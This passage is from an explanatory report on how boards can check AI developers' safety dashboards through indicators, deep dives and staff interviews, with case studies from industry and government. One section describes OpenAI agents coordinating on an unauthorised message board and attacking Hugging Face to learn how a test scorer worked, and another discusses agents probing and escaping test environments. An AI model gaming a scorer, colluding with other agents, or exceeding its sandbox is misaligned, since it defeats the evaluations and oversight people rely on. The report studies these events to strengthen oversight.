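The pairs also need a rule for the opposite disagreement, when an incident happens while its leading indicator is green. A reviewer should then find out whether the control failed or the indicator measured the wrong thing. For example, if Anthropic had used the first pair, a breach from a test environment that had passed its escape test would have shown that the test was too easy.

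The board should approve the rule before anyone knows the results, and someone outside the team being measured should run the inquiry. The status should stay amber until that person has explained the disagreement with evidence. "We have had no incidents" should not count as an explanation, because the lack of incidents is one of the indicators that disagree. Following Davis-Besse, the rule should also cover repeated workarounds, such as restarting the same monitor every week.

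Too many pairs would make the rule unworkable. If each indicator had a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by chance in any month, 20 independent indicators would produce at least one false alarm in 64% of months, and five would do so in 23%. HSE recommends a few indicators for the main risks, partly because busy managers lose interest in long lists.

### Do leading indicators predict serious harm?

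Nobody has shown that any leading indicator for AI predicts serious harm. An executive could reasonably ask why a worsening indicator should delay a release when no harm has followed from it before. Even in the process industries, IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, warns that leading metrics "are also not predictive of the future".

The objection is correct, but the missing evidence would be very hard to get even if the indicators worked, because it would require several serious incidents. Suppose that five developers with good indicators each have a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year, and five with bad indicators each have a 10% chance. Even with that fivefold difference, there is a 53% chance that none of the ten would have an incident in a given year, which would leave nothing to compare.

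They can test the indicators against smaller, more frequent events instead. A developer could check whether teams with more overdue findings also have more near misses or lose more often in red-team exercises. A link to near misses would be better evidence than an executive's opinion, but it would not prove a link to catastrophes, which may have different causes, as Texas City showed. If an indicator doesn't correlate with any of these events after a couple of years, the developer should replace it.

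Some leading indicators are useful even if they don't predict anything. A board can't interpret a record of zero incidents without knowing what share of agent activity was monitored. Each overdue finding is a known vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

Developers could also learn from past incidents by checking which conditions changed beforehand. Outsiders can do little of this work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and browser history. The developer holds those records, and after an agent escaped its test environment, could check whether it had probed the environment's limits in the preceding weeks. If it had, the number of such probes would be a good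 candidate for the next leading indicator.

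## What does a deep dive find that a dashboard leaves out?

A deep dive finds the evidence behind a rating, including the doubts and exceptions that managers dropped when they summarised that evidence. At the invented AI company, a director could trace "Safeguards: on track" from the executive through the head of department and team lead to the engineer. She would probably find the 70% rate for languages other than English within an afternoon.

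Leading and lagging indicators show a board only the conditions that somebody thought to measure. A reviewer who reads the records and watches the work can also find problems that nobody was measuring. But a deep dive covers only one item at a time, so its value depends heavily on which item the reviewer gets and what the board does with the findings.

### The procedure

1. Pick two green items, one because its failure would do the most harm and one at random. Someone other than the reviewer should pick, because a reviewer who knows that both items are green will find it hard to rate them afresh. That person can also slip in an amber or red item now and then.
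2. Turn the rating into a claim that could be false. "Agent testing: on track" could mean almost anything, but "no agent under test can reach the internet" is either true or false.
3. Trace the claim to its evidence. The reviewer asks each person in the reporting chain what they relied on, and stops only at something that nobody has summarised, such as a log, a test result or a machine. If the trail ends at a written policy, the reviewer has learned what ought to happen, not what does.
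4. Watch the work. For example, the reviewer sits with an engineer who is setting up a test and asks the engineer to try opening a website from inside it.
5. Set a rating and write down the reasons before seeing the reported one.
6. Log the gap between the two ratings, with the date, the version of the system and the manager's explanation.

After two quarters, an invented log might look like this.

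| Item | Reported | Reviewer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test cannot reach the internet | Green | Red | Two of nine test environments had an open connection |
| Backups of critical systems | Green | Green | No gap |
| Incident training for staff | Amber | Green | The manager had counted people who had left as untrained |
| Filter performance | Green | Amber | The latest test was four months old |

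The log should include items where the reviewers agreed with the dashboard, or nobody can tell how often the dashboard is right. If reviewers never rate an item higher than its manager did, the managers may be too optimistic, or the reviewers may feel they have to find problems.

### Random and unannounced choices

Suppose a board has time for two deep dives a quarter on a dashboard with 12 green items. It picks one item at random and also picks the item that could do the most harm. If three of the greens are false, the random pick has a 25% chance of selecting one of them each quarter, and a 68% chance of selecting at least one over a year. If only one green is false, the chance over a year is 29%. The board needs the second pick because random picks alone could easily miss the worst problem on the dashboard.

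The random pick is for the items that nobody considers risky. If the board always examined the biggest risk, the managers of the other 11 items would know that nobody was going to check theirs. An item should also go back into the draw after a deep dive, because a manager who knew that January's review was the last for the year could relax until December.

Deep dives chosen at random can in principle show how common false greens are, but a board does too few to learn much. At four a year, 12 would take three years. If all 12 confirmed the green rating, the share of false greens could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

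Telling the team in advance which item will be reviewed weakens the test. With two weeks' notice, a team can rerun an old test or close its overdue security findings. That work benefits the company, but the reviewer no longer sees the team's normal state. If the visit is a complete surprise, though, the one engineer who understands the system may be on holiday. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the item on the morning of the review, copy the records straight away, and allow a few days for the interviews.

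### Executives on Deepwater Horizon

Visiting the work helps only if the visitor examines the right hazard. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean toured the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned. Within hours the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins studied the tour in *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011).

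The executives took safety seriously, but asked mostly about hazards such as falls. They entered the drillers' cabin while the crew was trying to make sense of a pressure test, which was meant to show that the well was sealed. The executives left so the crew could concentrate. One of them later asked how the test had gone and got a reassuring answer, but the crew had misread the result. Hopkins argued that the executives should have used the visit to check how the crew was controlling the risk of a blowout.

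BP had made a similar mistake at its refineries, where it judged process safety by injury rates. In the visitors' defense, leaving a busy crew alone is usually sensible, and nobody had told them that the test was in doubt. A better plan would have been to decide before the visit which control to examine. An executive examining the pressure test could have asked beforehand which result would make the crew stop work, then looked at the readings instead of asking whether they were good.

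### Independent ratings of government projects

Governments often have outside reviewers give a project a delivery-confidence rating, which is the reviewers' own judgement of whether it will succeed. The office of New Zealand's Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) offers a five-level scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". At the middle level, "possible", the project has problems in key areas, but managers could probably solve them if they acted promptly. At the lowest level, the problems do not appear solvable at this stage, and the project may need a new schedule or may no longer be viable. Reviewers base the rating on documents, interviews, their experience of similar projects and good-practice guidelines.

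The rating covers only what the reviewers set out to examine. After a review of a technical design, for example, GCDO expects the rating to express confidence in that design, so a director who sees "likely" beside a project should ask what the reviewers looked at. An independent rating can also be wrongly green, as happened at Crossrail.

### Crossrail's project representative

The Crossrail project built London's Elizabeth line. Crossrail Ltd, a subsidiary of Transport for London (TfL), ran it for its two sponsors, TfL and the UK's Department for Transport. The company planned to open the line's central section in December 2018 and announced only that August that it could not. By the end of the year, the available funding had risen from £14.8 billion to £17.6 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019).

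The sponsors had hired a second source of information, a team of five from the engineering firm Jacobs, known as the project representative, which worked inside Crossrail Ltd and reported to them. *Sponsoring a Major Project* (2024), an independent review for the Department for Transport that drew on interviews with nearly 100 people, concluded that the representative's reports contained relevant warnings but "did not land effectively". Looking back, interviewees thought the representative had not pressed hard enough on the risks in systems integration (making trains, signals, tunnels and stations work together) and commissioning (the testing and approval a railway needs before it opens). The National Audit Office had praised the representative's strong challenge in 2014, but the main work then was tunnelling, so both judgements may be right.

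Crossrail Ltd gave its board and sponsors a more cheerful picture. The National Audit Office found that the company's reports emphasised finished work over remaining risks. The company managed the work with a schedule of contractor deadlines, and told the sponsors that this schedule was the critical path, the chain of tasks that decides when a project can finish. But the schedule was a set of largely separate plans that did not show how the remaining jobs depended on one another. Crossrail Ltd updated it with more challenging deadlines in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and key contracts soon fell behind again.

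In February 2018 the programme director told the sponsors that the schedule "has always been ambitious and intended to drive behaviour". He added that the main contractors' own programmes, added together, would end in 2020. That total could overstate the time needed, because some jobs can overlap. Even so, the sponsors had heard ten months before the planned opening that the contractors' plans implied a date more than a year later, and the official date remained unchanged for another six months.

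The representative could only warn, because Crossrail Ltd did not have to answer its reports, and reassurances from the company's executives weakened the effect of those reports. The sponsors' own team of 10 to 15 people had little experience of building or running a railway, and the Department for Transport says the executives often "batted back or out gunned" the team. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, NISTA's predecessor, reviewed the project in 2015 and 2017 and both times rated it Amber/Green, the second-best of five ratings. Crossrail Ltd's own external reviewers, in 2017 and 2018, also failed to foresee the scale of the trouble.

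The sponsors' formal powers depended on the forecast cost, which hardly rose for six years because Crossrail Ltd was paying for overruns out of its contingency fund. The sponsors could not take direct action until May 2017, when there was almost nothing left to cut or postpone. The overruns were visible in the contingency fund, as figures that the National Audit Office took from Crossrail Ltd's reports show.

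| Month | Contingency left | Estimated cost of remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | £1,857 million | £1,547 million |
| September 2015 | £1,510 million | £1,175 million |
| September 2016 | £452 million | £456 million |
| September 2017 | £243 million | £378 million |
| September 2018 | £84 million | £574 million |

In the year to September 2016, Crossrail Ltd used more than £1 billion of the fund, and the expected cost of the remaining risks rose above the money set aside for them. TfL held another £600 million, so the project had not run out of money. But a reviewer who compared the two figures could have questioned a green status almost two years before the announcement. The auditors had hindsight, but they worked largely from the same progress reports the board and sponsors received.

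Watching the work would also have helped. The main programme of tests with moving trains began in January 2019, about 11 months late. A reviewer who asked to see these tests in June 2018, six months before the planned opening, would have learned that they had not started. The sponsors could order deeper reviews of particular topics under their contract with the representative, but they rarely did.

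Nick Smallwood, then head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, drew a similar lesson in his foreword to the Department for Transport's review. He wanted review teams to examine the source data, visit sites and meet the people doing the work. For the largest projects, he suggested longer but less frequent deep dives, because short reviews may be superficial. His advice is more persuasive because his own agency had produced the two Amber/Green ratings.

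Better evidence might not have changed anything, because nobody had to act on it. The sponsors did not require Crossrail Ltd to respond to the representative's reports until after the delay became public. A board could go further and decide in advance that the reviewer's rating replaces the manager's whenever it is worse, unless the directors record their reasons for keeping the manager's rating.

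### Six days at OpenAI

A dashboard would count the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as one incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone on a test of its hacking skills.

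Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they worked there for six days in total. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

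OpenAI fixed the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour

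METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigation did not cover three other topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

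The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way would contain much more about the attackers than about the other agents on the board. After the investigators pointed out that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. The investigators then tested for completeness by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They had also mistaken a recurring label in the messages for a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

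Wijk and colleagues also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. There may be good security reasons for this, but it meant that nobody on the team could rerun the test on the model with one condition changed. That experiment would have been the most direct way to answer OpenAI's own question about whether the test had contributed.

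OpenAI had already disclosed the message board's existence on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. One of the investigators notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their work had begun a week before that talk. The investigators added a detailed account of how the agents organised themselves and why they joined in. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

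These findings affect the remedy, because OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding the answers if the agents had wanted them. An agent that attacks another company to find out how its work will be marked could do the same on other tests, so OpenAI would also need to look at impossible tasks and what its models do when they cannot succeed.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It covered events before and after the attack in 37 pages, while the investigators' report covered a narrower subject in 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators depended on OpenAI's data. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

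### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained. The agreement let the investigators publish the broad scope and terms of their work, and their report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot see the missing material, but they know that the investigators, who had seen it, thought the conclusions held without it.

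OpenAI also commented on the draft, and Wijk and colleagues corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone. They knew that embarrassing OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their substantive findings.

Critics in the AI safety community called the team too small and the scope too narrow. They asked why the investigation should stop on 13 July, since OpenAI had said at Black Hat that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising its systems after 13 July. Some argued that no other industry would call a review independent if the company could edit it and decide whether to invite the reviewers again. They wanted reviewers to have powers like those of air-crash investigators. One thought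 the team should have withdrawn when it could not examine how the behaviour began.

Defenders replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice and that the report was far better than the company's account alone. The investigators praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and the transcripts supported this.

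The report is good evidence within its scope, as its defenders argue, but the critics are right about that scope. The investigators reached their own answers to the seven questions, and OpenAI probably did not shape those answers, since several were unwelcome to it. But OpenAI had the final say over which questions they could answer. A board should treat the report much as it would treat a review of a technical design under New Zealand's guidance, and should not take it as reassurance about OpenAI's safeguards, which the team was not allowed to assess.

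### Depth against speed

According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was narrower, and its report still came out 44 days after the period it covered. The team could have published earlier if it had stopped after the planned two days, but the report would have been based on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

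A slow deep dive is a bigger problem at an AI developer than on a railway. Crossrail took two decades from its beginnings to its full timetable, so a finding about its schedule could stay useful for years. If an AI developer releases a new model every eight weeks, a deep dive into a model's behaviour that starts on release day and takes six weeks will describe the current model for only two weeks after it finishes. Completing the same work in one week would extend that to seven.

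Findings about a company stay useful for longer than findings about a model. OpenAI had already deactivated the main model by the time the Hugging Face report appeared, so the investigators' findings about its character were mostly useful for judging its successors. But the investigators also found that agents OpenAI believed it had isolated could contact one another. This weakness in OpenAI's systems could affect any model that ran on them until OpenAI fixed it.

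Smallwood's advice to do longer reviews less often therefore suits only part of an AI developer's dashboard. Reviewers could spend a few days on each new model, and several weeks once a year on things that change slowly, such as how the developer isolates its tests, who reads the alerts and how it decides to release a model. Each finding in the log should also have an expiry condition, such as "valid until the model, its tools or its permissions change". When one of these changes, the rating should go back to amber until somebody repeats the relevant part of the review.

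### Who has the skill?

A director can do some of a deep dive without technical training. She can pick an item at random, insist on a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and follow it down the reporting chain until someone produces a record. Judging the record is harder, because at an AI developer it may be thousands of pages of an agent's reasoning, full of abbreviations the agent invented.

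Even specialists can have too much material to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. The three investigators had six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they considered the agents less reliable than people.

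Specialists without ties to the company are also hard to find. Crossrail's sponsors allowed other teams from the representative's firm to work elsewhere on the project, under rules to manage the conflict of interest, because a ban might have put off qualified applicants. Many of the representative's staff stayed from the start of the project until 2021. The sponsors valued the continuity, but several people told the Department for Transport's reviewer that they worried about groupthink. He recommended rotating such staff regularly.

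A board that hires specialists still needs the skill to judge their findings. Crossrail's sponsors had expert warnings but nobody with enough seniority and railway experience to decide which were critical. An AI developer's board would need at least one director or adviser who can read a technical finding and argue about it with the head of research. Outside reviewers also need help from the company's own experts, who are likely to be busiest just after an incident. A developer could decide in advance which staff will assist an investigation, and free them from other work when one starts.

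## Do skip-level interviews bring out what managers leave out?

Skip-level interviews bring out what managers leave out if enough staff know about the problem and expect no harm from describing it. They can reveal facts that no record contains, for example that engineers skipped a test because the schedule was too tight. But a reviewer who hears of no problems can't tell whether staff know of none or are afraid to report them.

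Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times report on these emails. The Times saw the emails, so the warning is well supported, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures rests on the employees' word. If the executives did not pass the warning on, a director's best chance of hearing it was to ask the staff below the executives.

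### Setting up the interviews

The reviewer chooses whom to interview from the payroll or the system's access list, because a manager who suggests names will tend to suggest people who are happy with the project. About half the interviewees should be chosen at random. The rest should be people who are likely to know about any problems, such as engineers who answer alarms at night, or staff who left the team in the past six months and have less to fear from its manager.

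A senior executive is often the wrong person to conduct a skip-level interview. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational. The researchers chose two manufacturing units and two research units whose staff had given very different answers to company survey questions about speaking up. When people explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own bosses. The study covers one company and records what people believed, not what happened to those who spoke up. It is still a good reason to use an internal auditor or an outsider, because a vice-president who skips two levels may be the person staff fear.

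Everyone answers the same questions in the same order, without first seeing the official rating. Five questions would fill half an hour:

- What colour would you give this item, and why?
- What would have to happen for it to turn red?
- What do you know about it that the report leaves out?
- Has anyone asked you to change or drop a result?
- Which record would confirm what you have told me?

Because the questions are the same at every level, the reviewer can compare the answers. Suppose an AI developer's dashboard shows its monitoring of AI agents as green, and 14 people give these answers.

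| Level | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and department heads | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Team leads | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineers | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the engineers are worried, their team leads are less worried, and nobody above the team leads is worried. The reviewer should therefore look closely at what the team leads wrote and what the department heads did with it. The engineers may be wrong, since each sees only part of the system and a department head may know that a repair is due next week. An interview is also only inquiry, which auditors consider weak evidence. The fifth question addresses this by leading the reviewer to a record, as Helen Toner's request for the safety committee's documentation did.

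The reviewer protects interviewees' identities by keeping the notes off the company's systems and reporting answers only for groups of at least five people. In the example, the reviewer would have to combine the two upper levels before anyone else saw the table. Interviewing a few people with no connection to the item also helps, because an invitation then doesn't show that someone is involved with it. The reviewer has to explain the limits of confidentiality before the first question, because a court could demand the notes and some dangers are too urgent to keep confidential.

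The staff should hear within a month or so what came up in the interviews, what the company has done about it and what it has decided not to do.

### How many people to ask

If a share *k* of the staff know of a problem and a share *s* of those would mention it, the chance that one random interview reveals it is *k* × *s*. The chance that at least one of *n* interviews reveals it is 1 − (1 − *ks*)ⁿ, by the discovery sampling formula. If 30% of staff know of the problem and half of those would mention it, the chance that eight interviews reveal it is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%.

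| Share of those who know who would say so | Chance of hearing it in eight interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94% | 9 |
| Half | 73% | 19 |
| A tenth | 22% | 99 |

When staff are afraid to reveal a problem, persuading more of them to speak can help more than adding interviews. If only a tenth of those who know about the problem would speak, doubling the interviews from eight to 16 raises the chance of hearing about it from 22% to 39%. Persuading half of them to speak raises the chance to 73% with the original eight interviews.

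How much a board can conclude from silence also depends on how willing interviewees are to speak up. Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that a green item is really red, and eight interviewees mention no problem. If half of those who knew of one would have mentioned it, the chance falls to about 6%. If only a tenth would have, it falls to 16%, and the board has learned almost nothing.

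The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. If a manager has warned the whole team to keep quiet, all eight may stay silent, and the true chance of hearing about the problem is lower than the figure in the table.

### Managers' visits to hospital wards

The best experimental evidence on senior managers who go to front-line staff and ask about problems comes from American hospitals, where the average effect was negative. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) randomly selected 92 hospitals for a safety survey, then randomly chose 24 of them to run an 18-month programme, which 20 completed.

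In each work area, such as an emergency department or a surgical ward, four senior managers were each supposed to spend 30 minutes to two hours watching the work. Staff could also raise safety concerns at an open meeting. Managers and staff then listed the problems, decided what to do about them and reported back. A full cycle took about three months.

Nurses rated on a five-point scale whether their area's performance was improving. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 areas with the programme, while it stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas at other hospitals. The programme was meant to raise the ratings, but after adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimated that it lowered them slightly, by 0.17 points.

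Tucker and Singer suspect that the managers raised hopes and then disappointed them. The average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. In one emergency department, staff spent a whole meeting scoring problems by importance, and the hospital solved none of them. A safety officer at another hospital said that once managers have made people aware of problems, "if they don't see resolutions, then it becomes a bone of contention". In *Popularity of safety walks surges*, an article from the trade publication Relias Media, Singer advises hospitals to do something else if they will not fully commit to such visits.

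Results were better where a senior manager was responsible for getting problems fixed, and where more of the solved problems were easy ones that took less than 30 days. On one ward that improved, managers saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses and moved it to a larger space. Solving the most serious problems had no detectable link with the nurses' ratings. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result, because nobody assigned the approaches at random, and the finding about easy problems comes from only 24 areas in eight hospitals.

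The trial measured nurses' opinions because the hospitals would not share their incident figures. Nurses who had just helped to list 19 problems may have noticed more faults even if care was no worse than before. The trial also didn't test whether the visits uncovered anything that managers' reports had hidden. Its hospitals recorded 1,245 problems, so staff were willing to name some, but many may already have been familiar.

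Staff who saw no response to the first round of interviews may say less to the board in the second. An easy repair within a week or two would show them that speaking up has an effect. The board should still put serious problems ahead of easy ones, because an AI developer may have one very serious fault, where a hospital ward has many small ones. If an engineer says that a test environment has an open internet connection, that should be fixed before the broken alarm dashboard, even if the dashboard is quicker to fix.

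### Culture examinations at Dutch banks

Regulators can question a company's people too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), concluded that supervision based on "figures and facts" was not enough, according to its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. DNB began to examine how the people running financial companies behaved, and VoxEU calls it the first supervisor in the world to treat behaviour and culture as risk factors. DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* reports that the bank's early work included roughly 30 surveys at banks, insurers and pension funds from May 2011.

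DNB had completed some 50 examinations by 2015 and had covered a further 19 banks by the time it published *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023). Finsia, an Australian finance body, says that most of about 100 assessments revealed patterns of behaviour that could put the business at risk. That share is hard to interpret, because DNB usually examined banks it was already concerned about. A risky pattern, such as a board that never argues with its chief executive, also doesn't prove that any report was false.

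DNB's researchers concluded in 2023 that behaviour at banks had improved, but they were judging their employer's programme, and Dutch banks changed for many other reasons after the crisis. Wijnand Nuijts, who led the work, said it was no panacea. His team had only 13 experts, so a regulator would not need a large staff to do similar work at the handful of companies that build frontier models. Its interviewers would have a clear advantage over a company's own because the company could not fire them.

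### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

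*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the events. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Balesni said that OpenAI named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

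The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he had first removed company secrets from the proposal. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had received this access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account in Financial Express, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. All three believe the stated reasons were a pretext and the real reason was their safety work.

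OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. OpenAI agreed with the letter's call to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said it was finalising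 contracts with outside safety assessors.

OpenAI has published few details of the alleged violations, since it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The accounts could also both be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics.

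OpenAI's directors could easily check one part of the dispute. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say in their letter that the company was writing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. The directors could read the dated versions of the policies and the permissions the three had received, then compare how the company treated the three with how it treated other staff who had done the same things.

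What interviews reveal depends on what the remaining staff believe. In their letter, the three said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed. Korbak later said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups. These accounts are secondhand and come from one side of the dispute. But the effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, because the staff don't know the grounds either. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI staff became less willing to talk to a reviewer, but if the share of people who would disclose a problem they knew about fell from half to a tenth, eight interviews would probably miss it.

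### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers and whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

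Much of what a reviewer hopes to hear would fall outside these rules. An engineer who says the monitoring should be rated amber is not reporting a catastrophic danger. Someone who works on the company's products may notice a fault in a safeguard but have no official role in managing risk. Private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients, so an employee who speaks to one can't count on SB 53's protection.

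A board that wants honest answers therefore has to promise interviewees more protection than the law gives them. It could state in writing that nobody will lose a job, bonus or shares because of an honest answer to a reviewer, even a mistaken one. It could also require an independent director to examine the evidence before approving the dismissal of anyone interviewed in the past year. This would protect the company too when the dismissal was justified.

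In a letter dated 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that put growth before safety (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). An OpenAI employee who takes evidence about the attack to the attorney general would now be helping the other side in a lawsuit, and may find that harder than answering a director's questions.

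### Secret projects, large equity stakes and small teams

Secrecy makes random interviews much less useful. Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff, and only the ten people on a secret project know that its new model is hard to monitor. If each of the ten has a 50% chance of saying so when interviewed, eight random interviews across the research staff have a 4% chance of revealing the problem. Eight interviews within the project have a chance of over 99%, or 57% if each person has only a 10% chance of saying so. The reviewer therefore needs a complete list of projects, including the secret ones, and permission to interview the people on them.

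Skip-level interviews may reveal less at OpenAI as its security improves. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Staff had complained about such weaknesses to its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Tighter access would be sensible, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

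Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in October, its staff should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except in certain categories such as model architectures. With a written list, staff know what they can't share. But the three OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, because some new ones could make a model's reasoning harder to follow. A better rule would protect a design by withholding how it works, but let staff describe its effect ("the new model writes down much less of its reasoning").

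Large shareholdings give staff a personal reason to keep quiet. If an engineer has $4 million in shares that she will forfeit if she leaves this year, and thinks there is a 2% chance that an honest answer will get her fired, that answer has an expected cost of $80,000. Owning shares can also make it easier to believe that a safeguard is good enough when a delay would reduce their value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company, Transformer reported. Few people would do the same, so reviewers should also interview contractors and others who hold no shares, and former employees if the company releases them in writing from any duty to withhold information from reviewers.

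In a large department, a reviewer can protect people with a method that statisticians call randomised response. The reviewer asks a question such as "Do you know of a serious fault that the report leaves out?" Each person secretly tosses a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person knows of a fault. If 260 of 400 people answer "yes", about 200 did so because the coin landed heads. That leaves about 60 of the other 200, or 30%, who know of a fault. The margin of error is roughly nine percentage points. With 40 people it would be about 30 points, which would make the result nearly useless.

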